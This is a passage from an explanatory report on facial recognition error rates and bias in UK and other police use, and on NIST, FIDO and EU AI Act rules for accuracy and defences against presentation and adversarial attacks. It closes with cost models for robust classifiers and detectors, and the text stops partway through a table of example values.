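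British police make about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software returns the most similar faces that score above a threshold. A trained operator compares them with the picture and passes any apparent match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

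The best evidence on how often the software picks out the wrong people is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office released that December. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The table shows the results with a threshold, and its last five columns give the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

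| Threshold | Right person found | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 found another 1.6% of the people in the database. It also raised the overall FPIR from 0.2% to 2.7%, and almost all of the increase came from searches for Asian and Black people. The rate for Black men was only 0.4% at 0.80, so the combined rate for Black people doesn't show the very large difference between men and women.

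The exact ratios are uncertain. The 0.04% for white people represents about one false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so one more or one fewer would greatly change any ratio based on it. The 9.9% comes from 60 Black women, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. But the differences themselves are too large to be due to chance. At the high threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches, but miss rates differed between groups. The software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

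A false match usually harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the submitted picture and may become a suspect as a result. Most of these people belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be the false top candidates if the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates. A threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone but distributes the remaining ones less evenly. Without one, Black women's share was 4%, because every search then returns somebody.

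These rates may not hold in real searches. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The test pictures were also mostly sharp and well posed. Blurred pictures can lower the scores of both right and wrong matches, and the laboratory warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for such pictures. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs that Scottish police took between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for this purpose.

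### Why police wanted the lower threshold

UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

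According to the documents, both the bias and "operational effectiveness" fell significantly. DESIblitz quotes the council's lead for the database as saying that the decision to go back was "not taken lightly" and best protected the public from people who could cause harm. The officer said the council had reissued training and guidance, and was confident that these protected people from the bias.

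The fall from 56% to 14% is in potential matches, not all of which are correct. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If police pictures gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But police pictures are often much worse than the test pictures, and a blurred picture of the right person may well score below the higher threshold. To find out, the police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many identified the right person, which seems worthwhile because the decision affects thousands of searches a month.

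The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the police find over 99% of correct matches at their setting. The laboratory's table suggests that this corresponds to a threshold of around 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

In the written answer *Police*, Home Office minister Jones (2026) told Parliament that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The people most likely to be falsely matched had no say in the threshold. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact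 with the Home Office and the police.

### The replacement algorithm

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the laboratory tested a 2020 version of the software, which its supplier, Cognitec, has since updated several times. The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm, from the company Idemia.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers and a database of the same size. Across a wide range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no one when the person was not in it. The error rate was therefore zero for every group.

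Differences did appear outside that range. When the threshold was low enough to give an overall FPIR of 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. When the threshold was so high that the algorithm missed 5% of the people it should have identified, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. The result therefore supports using this algorithm at suitable settings, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if police again lowered the threshold to get more leads.

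By the rule of three, no false matches in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. This upper limit is higher in practice because each volunteer appeared in several searches, and higher still for a single group, such as the 60 Black women. The real database is also far larger, and the real pictures are worse. Jones answered carefully that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) went further in November and called it "without bias".

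Police forces are still waiting for the new algorithm. In late 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use in 2026. In March 2026 Jones said police would test it in the coming months, and in November the Home Office said forces could start to introduce it from 2027.

### Live cameras

Live face recognition alerts officers within seconds, so they may stop an innocent person on the spot. Its watchlists are generally much shorter than the custody database.

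Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's software in realistic conditions. Volunteers walked through the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, and the testers later ran the video against different watchlists. At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. With 10,000 faces on the list, about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on it set off a false alert. With 1,000 faces, the rate was about one in 60,000, as the formula for longer lists predicts. Earlier versions recognised about 72% of people and falsely flagged about one in 1,000.

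The same software recognised only 83% of volunteers under 20. Mansfield attributed this partly to age and partly to crowding, since most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day and taller people hid some of the shorter ones from the camera. At a threshold of 0.6, he found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. But only seven volunteers had any false alerts at that setting, even against a watchlist of 178,000, and a test on so few cases can easily miss a real difference. False alerts were more common at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and Black volunteers had significantly more of them. Mansfield recommended that police stay at 0.6 or above where they can.

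A later test of Corsight's software used the same method. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds tested, 55 and 63 on Corsight's scale.

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of NEC cameras from 22 June to 31 October 2026. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reported that police had scanned about 900,000 faces after three months and credited the cameras with a "tangible increase in community safety". CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) gives the final figures. The cameras scanned about 1.38 million faces across 43 locations, and police made 122 arrests and counted nine wrong alerts. Officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none of them. Police Commissioner Col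 Blanch said nobody had complained.

Police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, or about one face in 150,000. That is roughly 25 times lower than in Mansfield's test with 10,000 faces on the list. The watchlist may have been shorter, the threshold higher or the software better. The police may also have left out false alerts that an operator dismissed before any officer approached the person. The share of alerts that were right is a more useful figure for the public. If each of the 122 arrests followed one correct alert and nine alerts were wrong, at least 93% were right. CaraComp contrasts this with a University of Essex study of other deployments, in which 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong.

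A very low error rate doesn't show that the cameras are worth having. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. They had one false match and made no arrests as a direct result of the technology. By contrast, the Home Office attributes 173 arrests in six months to fixed cameras in the Croydon district of London. Neither the London rail figures nor the Australian ones show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

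Even a correct match may lead to a stop that uncovers no offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops still count as correct matches, so the error rate doesn't show whether police should have made them.

### When officers check the match

Police defend their tolerance for false matches mainly by pointing to human review. In British searches of custody photographs, at least two people look at a match, and they must treat it as intelligence, not evidence. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software and not this review, so a high FPIR doesn't translate directly into wrongful arrests. But no one has measured how often officers catch the errors.

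By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee the police, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" in a statement that appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

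Inspectors then looked at how forces apply the safeguard, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of their November report. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little checking before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The inspectors gave no rate for these failures, but the safeguard can't justify a lower threshold when some users don't know about it.

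Officers can also carry out the check and still get it wrong. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a face search flagged him as a possible suspect. The force wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying that officers had made their own assessment of the images before they arrested him. By the force's account, then, human review failed to catch the software's mistake.

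Such failures are likely because the software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the picture, so a false match is usually a person who resembles the suspect. An officer who compares the two faces is repeating the software's test on the cases most likely to fool it, so the two checks are far from independent. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as phone records or proof of where the person was at the time.

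In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated the software's candidates as probable cause, the legal grounds that American police need for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. Police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach arrested Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers, after a face search reported a 93% match. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person, but an officer could easily read it that way.

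A witness may not provide an independent check either. In Detroit, a face search for a shop thief returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. The contractor picked out Williams, and police arrested him in 2020. Such a witness is likely to choose whoever looks most like the thief, and the software had selected Williams for the same reason. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one.

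## What laws and standards require

In most of the examples above, the people who ran or sold the system chose the error rate. But some rules set a maximum rate, some require only an "appropriate" one, and some require a defence against deliberate attack. American rules for online identity checks set a maximum rate and require a defence, because a low error rate on ordinary faces does little to stop an impostor with a mask.

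### Logging in with a face

SP 800-63B-4, a volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), sets the US limits for logging in with a face. Its requirements apply to federal agencies, except for their national security systems, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. It covers access to online services, not entry to buildings, so it doesn't apply to passport gates. In these guidelines, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

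The software must have a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, including groups by sex and skin tone if these affect its performance. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) should be below 5%. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST tightened the FMR limit from 1 in 1,000 to reflect better technology. The FNMR limit is 500 times the FMR limit because a rejected user can usually try again or log in another way. The threshold must be the same for everyone, so the group with the highest FMR determines how strict it has to be.

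False match rate (FMR) tests use impostors who make no effort to look like anyone else, so Temoshok and colleagues warn that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Because biometric traits aren't secret, an attacker can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from something the victim touched or capture an iris with a high-resolution camera. The victim can't replace these as easily as a stolen password.

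Face login must therefore include presentation attack detection, which checks for a photograph, mask or other fake in front of the camera. The guidelines recommend the same for fingerprints and irises, and ban voice comparison. Tests should show an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 0.07, meaning the whole system accepts fewer than 7 in 100 such attacks. A rate just under that limit is still nearly 700 times the highest permitted FMR, so the guidelines add other protections.

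One is a limit on attempts. A system may allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has a detector that meets the requirements. After that it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 50 failures, or 100 with a detector, it must turn biometric login off. An impostor who uses their own face has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. If an attacker's fakes each had an independent 7% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

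$$1-0.93^{10}\approx 0.52.$$

In practice, a photograph that has failed once will probably fail again, so an attacker with only one fake would do worse than this, though an attacker who can make several different fakes might come closer.

The second factor does more to stop such an attacker. The guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical device linked to the account, such as a phone or security key, so a convincing mask isn't enough to log in. The service must also offer every user a way to log in without biometrics.

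### Opening an account

A person opening an account may not have a registered device, so the service often compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), SP 800-63A-4, again sets the maximum FMR at 1 in 10,000, but requires an FNMR of 1% or lower. For remote checks, it requires, rather than recommends, an IAPAR below 0.07. The stricter wording makes sense when the service can't rely on a registered device.

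A service may also search its database to see whether an applicant already has an account under another name. The FPIR of this search must be at most 1 in 1,000 in a test on at least 90% as many faces as the real database holds. By the formula for longer lists, searching a million faces would require an FMR of about one in a billion. The service can't turn an applicant away until a person has reviewed the match, because the matching account may belong to the applicant's twin.

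No group defined by sex, age or skin tone may have an error rate more than 25% higher than the rate for the whole population. If the overall FMR is 1 in 10,000, for example, no group's FMR may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. The login volume has no such relative limit, so software with an overall FMR of one in a million could have an FMR ten times as high for a small group and still comply. The 25% rule would forbid that, but a difference of 25% is hard to measure. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the rule of 30 calls for about 300,000 comparisons per group, and even that many would give the group's rate only to within 30%.

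SP 800-63A-4 also explicitly requires an adversarial detector. A service that checks identities remotely must analyse all the images and video it receives for signs of manipulation or forgery, and for signs that the pictures didn't come from a real camera. NIST explains that comparing faces doesn't prevent these attacks, and a good forgery of the right person's face ought to match. In live video sessions, staff must also make random requests, such as asking applicants to move an object in front of their face, which can expose a forgery.

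NIST requires identity-checking services to test their software for detecting forged media on known forgeries and genuine media, record how many forgeries it misses, and give those figures on request to the organisations that rely on their checks. It also recommends that people review the software's decisions, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. NIST does set limits for software that checks whether a physical identity document is authentic, which may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. The lack of a limit for forged media is understandable given how quickly the tools for making it change, but it allows a service with a weak detector to comply as long as it documents the weakness.

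NIST lists the controls against injection attacks and forged media among the main changes in this revision, which replaced guidelines from 2017. Services may take time to adopt these controls. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, published its criteria for the new identity-proofing volume only in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, certificates under the previous revision are still valid, and their holders can wait to switch until their next assessment, which takes place every three years. A buyer therefore needs to check which revision a certificate covers.

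### Industry certification

The FIDO Alliance runs a voluntary certification scheme with similar limits. It has one programme for login devices and another for software that compares a selfie with an identity document. The Alliance calculates error rates per transaction, which may include several attempts, so its rates are not exactly equivalent to NIST's.

| Rules | False matches | False rejections | Accepted attacks (IAPAR) |
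|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, logging in | 1 in 10,000 for every group | under 5%, recommended | under 7%, recommended |
| NIST, opening an account remotely | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | under 7% |
| FIDO, login, levels 1 and 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 15% at level 1, 7% at level 2 |
| FIDO, login, levels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 15% at level 1+, 7% at level 2+ |
| FIDO, selfie and document, level 1 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 7% for each type of fake, 4% overall |
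| FIDO, selfie and document, level 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 5% or 7%, depending on how the software gets the document photograph | 7% for each type of fake, 4% overall |

The false match limits in the FIDO rows are the ones an independent laboratory tests. The limit for levels 1 and 2 is 1 in 100 because the test needs only 25 volunteers, who form 300 pairs, just enough by the rule of three to support a claim of 1%. The manufacturer also has to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000 and support it with its own data. The FIDO document is inconsistent about which login levels have a laboratory limit of 1 in 10,000. Its text assigns that limit to levels 2 and 2+, but its table assigns it to 1+ and 2+, which fits the number of volunteers better.

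FIDO's attack tests use 15 volunteers and 14 types of fake, and a device must stay within the limit for each type. Suppose a login device stopped 13 types completely but always accepted the other. Its average IAPAR would be about 7%, well within the 15% limit for level 1, but it would fail the test. Scoring each type separately is sensible because an attacker who discovers which fake works will keep using it.

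The programme does much less to test for injection attacks, in which forged video is sent directly to the software. A company that sells selfie-checking software must document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. The FIDO Alliance says later versions of the programme may include attempted attacks. For now, a certificate is evidence that the software resists photographs and masks, but not that it resists injection attacks.

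### An "appropriate" level in the EU

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, but it doesn't set a minimum score. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

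A declaration lets a buyer compare products, but how useful it is depends on which measures the provider chooses. For example, the supplier of the older British police software could truthfully have declared that the software found nearly everyone in the test database, without mentioning how much more often it produced false matches for Black women. The appropriate level of accuracy also depends on the use, so a provider would still need to consider the harm from errors and the base rates to defend its figure.

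Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a classifier is high-risk depends on its use. The list of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* includes remote biometric identification, safety components in critical infrastructure, and safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Face searches of a police database count as remote biometric identification, whether the pictures are live or stored. The Act separately bans police from using live identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as an ordinary passport gate, isn't high-risk under the biometric heading. Searching a personal photo library isn't high-risk either. Software that detects guns in school camera footage doesn't identify anyone and may also fall outside the list.

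AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, narrows "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera feature that exists only for convenience doesn't count as a safety component.

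The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the uses with the earlier date and medical devices among the products with the later one. So although Article 15 is law, no provider has to comply with it as of December 2026. Once it applies, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

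### Does Article 15 require a detector?

Whether a detector is required depends on one sentence about weaknesses specific to AI, under which technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate," measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as adversarial examples. One could read this as requiring a detector, because it uses "shall" and lists detection separately from prevention. On that reading, a provider that had built a robust classifier would have dealt only with prevention and would still need some way to notice attacks.

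But the words "where appropriate" come before the whole list, and the preceding sentence says that solutions must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Even where detection is appropriate, it may not require software that inspects each image. A provider could monitor queries to detect a black-box attacker, who may send hundreds of similar images to find one that works. A hospital could restrict who can change its scans and record every change. The European Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, mentions measures to prevent adversarial examples but doesn't mention detection.

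CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* supports this broader meaning of detection. It is meant to help providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and it defines a detection measure as one intended to identify attacks or attempted attacks. Such measures can use monitoring, the system's behaviour or the characteristics of the data, during training, deployment or operation. A component that examines incoming images would fit the definition, as would a monitor that detects unusual patterns of use.

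The draft's chapter on adversarial attacks covers detection separately from prevention, response, resolution and control. It also has sections on how to test a system against attacks, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and which results to accept. But one of the draft's guiding principles allows a provider to use other measures if a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. Another is that no set of measures can remove every risk.

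The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits a faintly altered photograph but not a person in a mask. Its definition of model evasion is wider and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Article 15 mentions both terms, so a provider can't ignore an attack just because the change is easy to see.

A manufacturer can also show compliance through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The manufacturer would still have to show how its general security measures deal with adversarial examples, but it wouldn't automatically need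 a detector.

Article 15 is better read as requiring resilience against attack and serious consideration of detection, but not an adversarial detector in every high-risk system. A provider would struggle to argue that detection is inappropriate if strangers can submit images, have a reason to cheat and would otherwise go unnoticed. A provider whose system has few plausible attackers and tight access controls has a much better case for other measures. Courts haven't settled the question and are unlikely to do so before the rules apply.

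European rules on digital identity wallets are much more explicit. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that organisations that issue credentials to these wallets, or that issue qualified electronic signatures, need a high level of identity proofing. That level requires certified detection of injection attacks and a comparable assessment of presentation attack detection, so a company that checks faces for this purpose can't simply argue that another measure is enough.

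### The state of the draft standard

The draft standard prEN 18282 went out to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but it is not yet a European standard and its text can still change. The European Parliament reports that only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, and that the others were still under development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

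Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements it covers. A provider that chooses another method has to prove compliance without that presumption. Many providers will therefore probably follow the standard, which gives the people who write it considerable influence over what "appropriate" means. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

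### Cars and medical devices

The AI Act doesn't apply directly to most AI in cars. Sector laws cover these systems, and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* those laws are expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Article 15 of the AI Act in due course. The regulation moved machinery to a similar arrangement, and its Articles 2 and 3 require the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules.

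Two voluntary standards deal with mistakes by a car's cameras and software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with a situation, such as a white lorry against a bright sky. It calls for developers to look for situations that could cause such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends safety work to AI components, including their training data, and calls for developers to support their safety claims with evidence. Neither standard gives a general error rate for a camera, so developers have to derive one from the harm a mistake could cause.

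ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It covers a stop sign that a car misreads because the paint has faded, but it is less clear whether it covers one that an attacker has put stickers on, since the attacker never touches the car or its network. UN Regulation No. 155 requires car makers to manage the risk of cyberattacks. It is binding in the EU and other places that apply it, but it doesn't specifically require a detector for altered road signs.

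In the US, the FDA's rule for retinal screening software requires developers to report error rates but doesn't limit them. FDA guidance is not binding, though a company that ignores it still has to satisfy the agency in some other way. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI medical devices to report performance for different groups of patients and to consider, among other threats, inputs altered to cause misclassification. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of many connected medical devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security weaknesses before the FDA will approve or clear the devices. Neither that law nor the draft guidance sets a minimum robust accuracy or requires a detector of altered images, so developers have to use the risks of their own devices to justify their choices on both.

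## Deciding whether a detector is worth having

Few rules explicitly require a detector, and most of those that do concern remote identity checks. For other uses, the designer has to judge whether attacks are likely and harmful enough to justify one. That depends on who would gain from a wrong label, whether they control the image, whether they can try repeatedly, whether they have an easier way to get the same result, and how much harm one successful attack would do.

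### Motive, opportunity and easier routes

Most of a classifier's mistakes benefit nobody, so nobody has a reason to cause them. The exceptions are mistakes in decisions that somebody wants to influence, such as whether a bank opens an account or a website takes down a post. Some people attack systems for money, while others do it out of spite or for fun.

An attacker who supplies the image can change every pixel, but one who can only alter the scene in front of somebody else's camera needs a change that still works at different distances, angles and light levels. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, point out that these conditions easily cancel out faint alterations. They add that an intruder who already controls the network or server has little use for an adversarial example, because the intruder can replace the whole image or change the output label.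 A disguised alteration would help only an intruder who is limited to making slight changes to the image.

An attacker can learn from repeated tries which changes help, but this works less well when answers come late or depend on several checks at once. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a spam filter at Facebook where a spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't get an immediate answer. The first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer.

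Attacking the classifier can be pointless if there is an easier way to get the same result. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Altering the medical record takes far less work than altering the scan without anyone noticing.

The cost of one success should include any repeats. A trick that opens one fraudulent account may open hundreds before anyone notices.

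### Six uses compared

| Use | Who gains from a wrong answer | Control over the image | Repeated tries | Easier route | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo search | Almost nobody | Full | Unlimited | None needed | A few seconds |
| Content moderation | People who post banned pictures | Full | Many, with new accounts | Post elsewhere | Slight to very severe |
| Retinal screening | Very few people | Clinic staff take the picture | Few | Change the record or swap the picture | Possible loss of sight |
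| Road signs | Vandals | Over the sign, not the camera | Many, with little feedback | Cover or remove the sign | Possibly a death |
| Opening an account by selfie | Fraudsters | Often full, through their own device | Several, across names and companies | Forge the document or steal an existing account | A stolen payment or loan |
| Police watchlist | Wanted people | Only over their own appearance | Few, with little feedback | Cover the face or stay away | A missed arrest |

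Photo search does not need a detector. The case for one is strongest when someone opens an account by selfie, because the applicant may be a criminal, controls the camera, and can take money that the company will never recover.

Content moderation is harder to judge. People who post banned pictures control them completely and can see whether a post stays up, but they can often evade moderation with simple edits such as cropping or blurring, which a detector of faint pixel changes may miss. A platform could use detectors only for categories where a single missed picture does great harm, such as images of child abuse, and rely on users' reports for the rest.

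In retinal screening, the patient normally wants a correct diagnosis. A dishonest clinic could profit from treating healthy eyes, but it could submit another patient's photograph, which would contain no alteration for a detector to find. Raff and colleagues note that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, because attacking a classifier takes more effort for less reward. Access controls and a log of every change suit the risks here better than a detector. The answer might be different if patients took the pictures at home and an insurer relied on the result.

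A vandal can cover or steal a road sign, which also misleads human drivers. But drivers would soon report a missing sign, whereas a sticker that people ignore and cars misread might stay up for months. The possible harm is serious enough for car makers to test their cars against such stickers, though the remedy could be checking signs against a map instead of adding a detector.

A wanted person can try to hide from a police camera by wearing a scarf. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern, worn on a hat, that researchers designed to defeat face recognition. It worked much less well on models it wasn't designed for, and a conspicuous sticker may attract unwanted attention. A detector would also have to examine the whole crowd. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would flag about 2,000 of 100,000 innocent passers-by, compared with 100 false alerts from face recognition itself in the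 earlier example.

### How much accuracy to give up for robustness

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of whether a company should replace its ordinary classifier with a robust one, which usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust one gives up, and p the share of images that attackers have altered. An ordinary mistake costs c_n, and a mistake that an attacker causes costs c_a. The model assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one is wrong no more often on altered images than on any others. The two classifiers cost the same when

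$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

The left side is the cost of the ordinary classifier's mistakes and the right side is the cost of the robust one's. Cancelling what they share leaves

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n(1-p)\,z.$$

Now the left side is what the robust classifier saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra ordinary mistakes cost. Writing r for c_a/c_n, the number of times worse an attacker's success is than an ordinary mistake, and solving for z gives

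$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}.$$

If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, r is 1 and the formula reduces to z = A·p. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and attackers who supply 1% of its images, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust replacement is then worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Equal costs are unrealistic in the cases that matter most. In Raff and colleagues' example of a mistaken loan, an honest borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, z rises to about 0.48, so even a robust classifier with 47% accuracy would break even. Nobody would want a yes-or-no classifier that does worse than a coin toss, so the result means that losses to attackers outweigh everything else and that the company should consider whether to use a classifier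 for this decision at all.

How often attacks occur matters as much as how much harm they do. If attackers alter one image in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the largest acceptable loss at the same r of 100 is only 0.94 of a point.

The assumption that every attack succeeds favours the robust classifier. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time. If the ordinary classifier is wrong on only 33% of altered images, the permitted loss in the equal-cost example drops from 0.95 to 0.28 of a point. The assumption that the robust classifier is as accurate on altered images as on ordinary ones also favours it, because real robust classifiers make more mistakes on altered images.

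Robust training also costs more, and can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. The paper's equation that includes this cost has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but its result for equally costly mistakes is right. If every mistake costs c, using the robust classifier saves money only when c(A·p − z) exceeds the extra training cost per image. Suppose the robust classifier is half a percentage point less accurate in the 95% example, each mistake costs $1, and training costs an extra $1 million. The company would save $0.0045 per image, so it would have to process about 222 million images to recover the extra training cost.

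Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust classifiers yet. They used their own judgement, not measurements, to estimate how likely and how costly each type of attack is. A company can replace those estimates with its own numbers, so the formula is more useful than the general verdict.

### When a detector pays for itself

A detector leaves the classifier's accuracy alone, but somebody has to deal with the images that it flags. Suppose that a person reviews each one and always reaches the right decision. The detector is then worth having if

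$$p\,s\,d\,c_a \;>\; \big((1-p)\,f+p\,d\big)\,c_r+K.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of images that attackers have manipulated | 0.0001 |
| s | Share of attacks that would succeed without the detector | 0.5 |
| d | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 0.8 |
| c_a | Cost of one successful attack | $10,000 |
| f | Share of genuine images that the detector wrongly flags | 0.02 |
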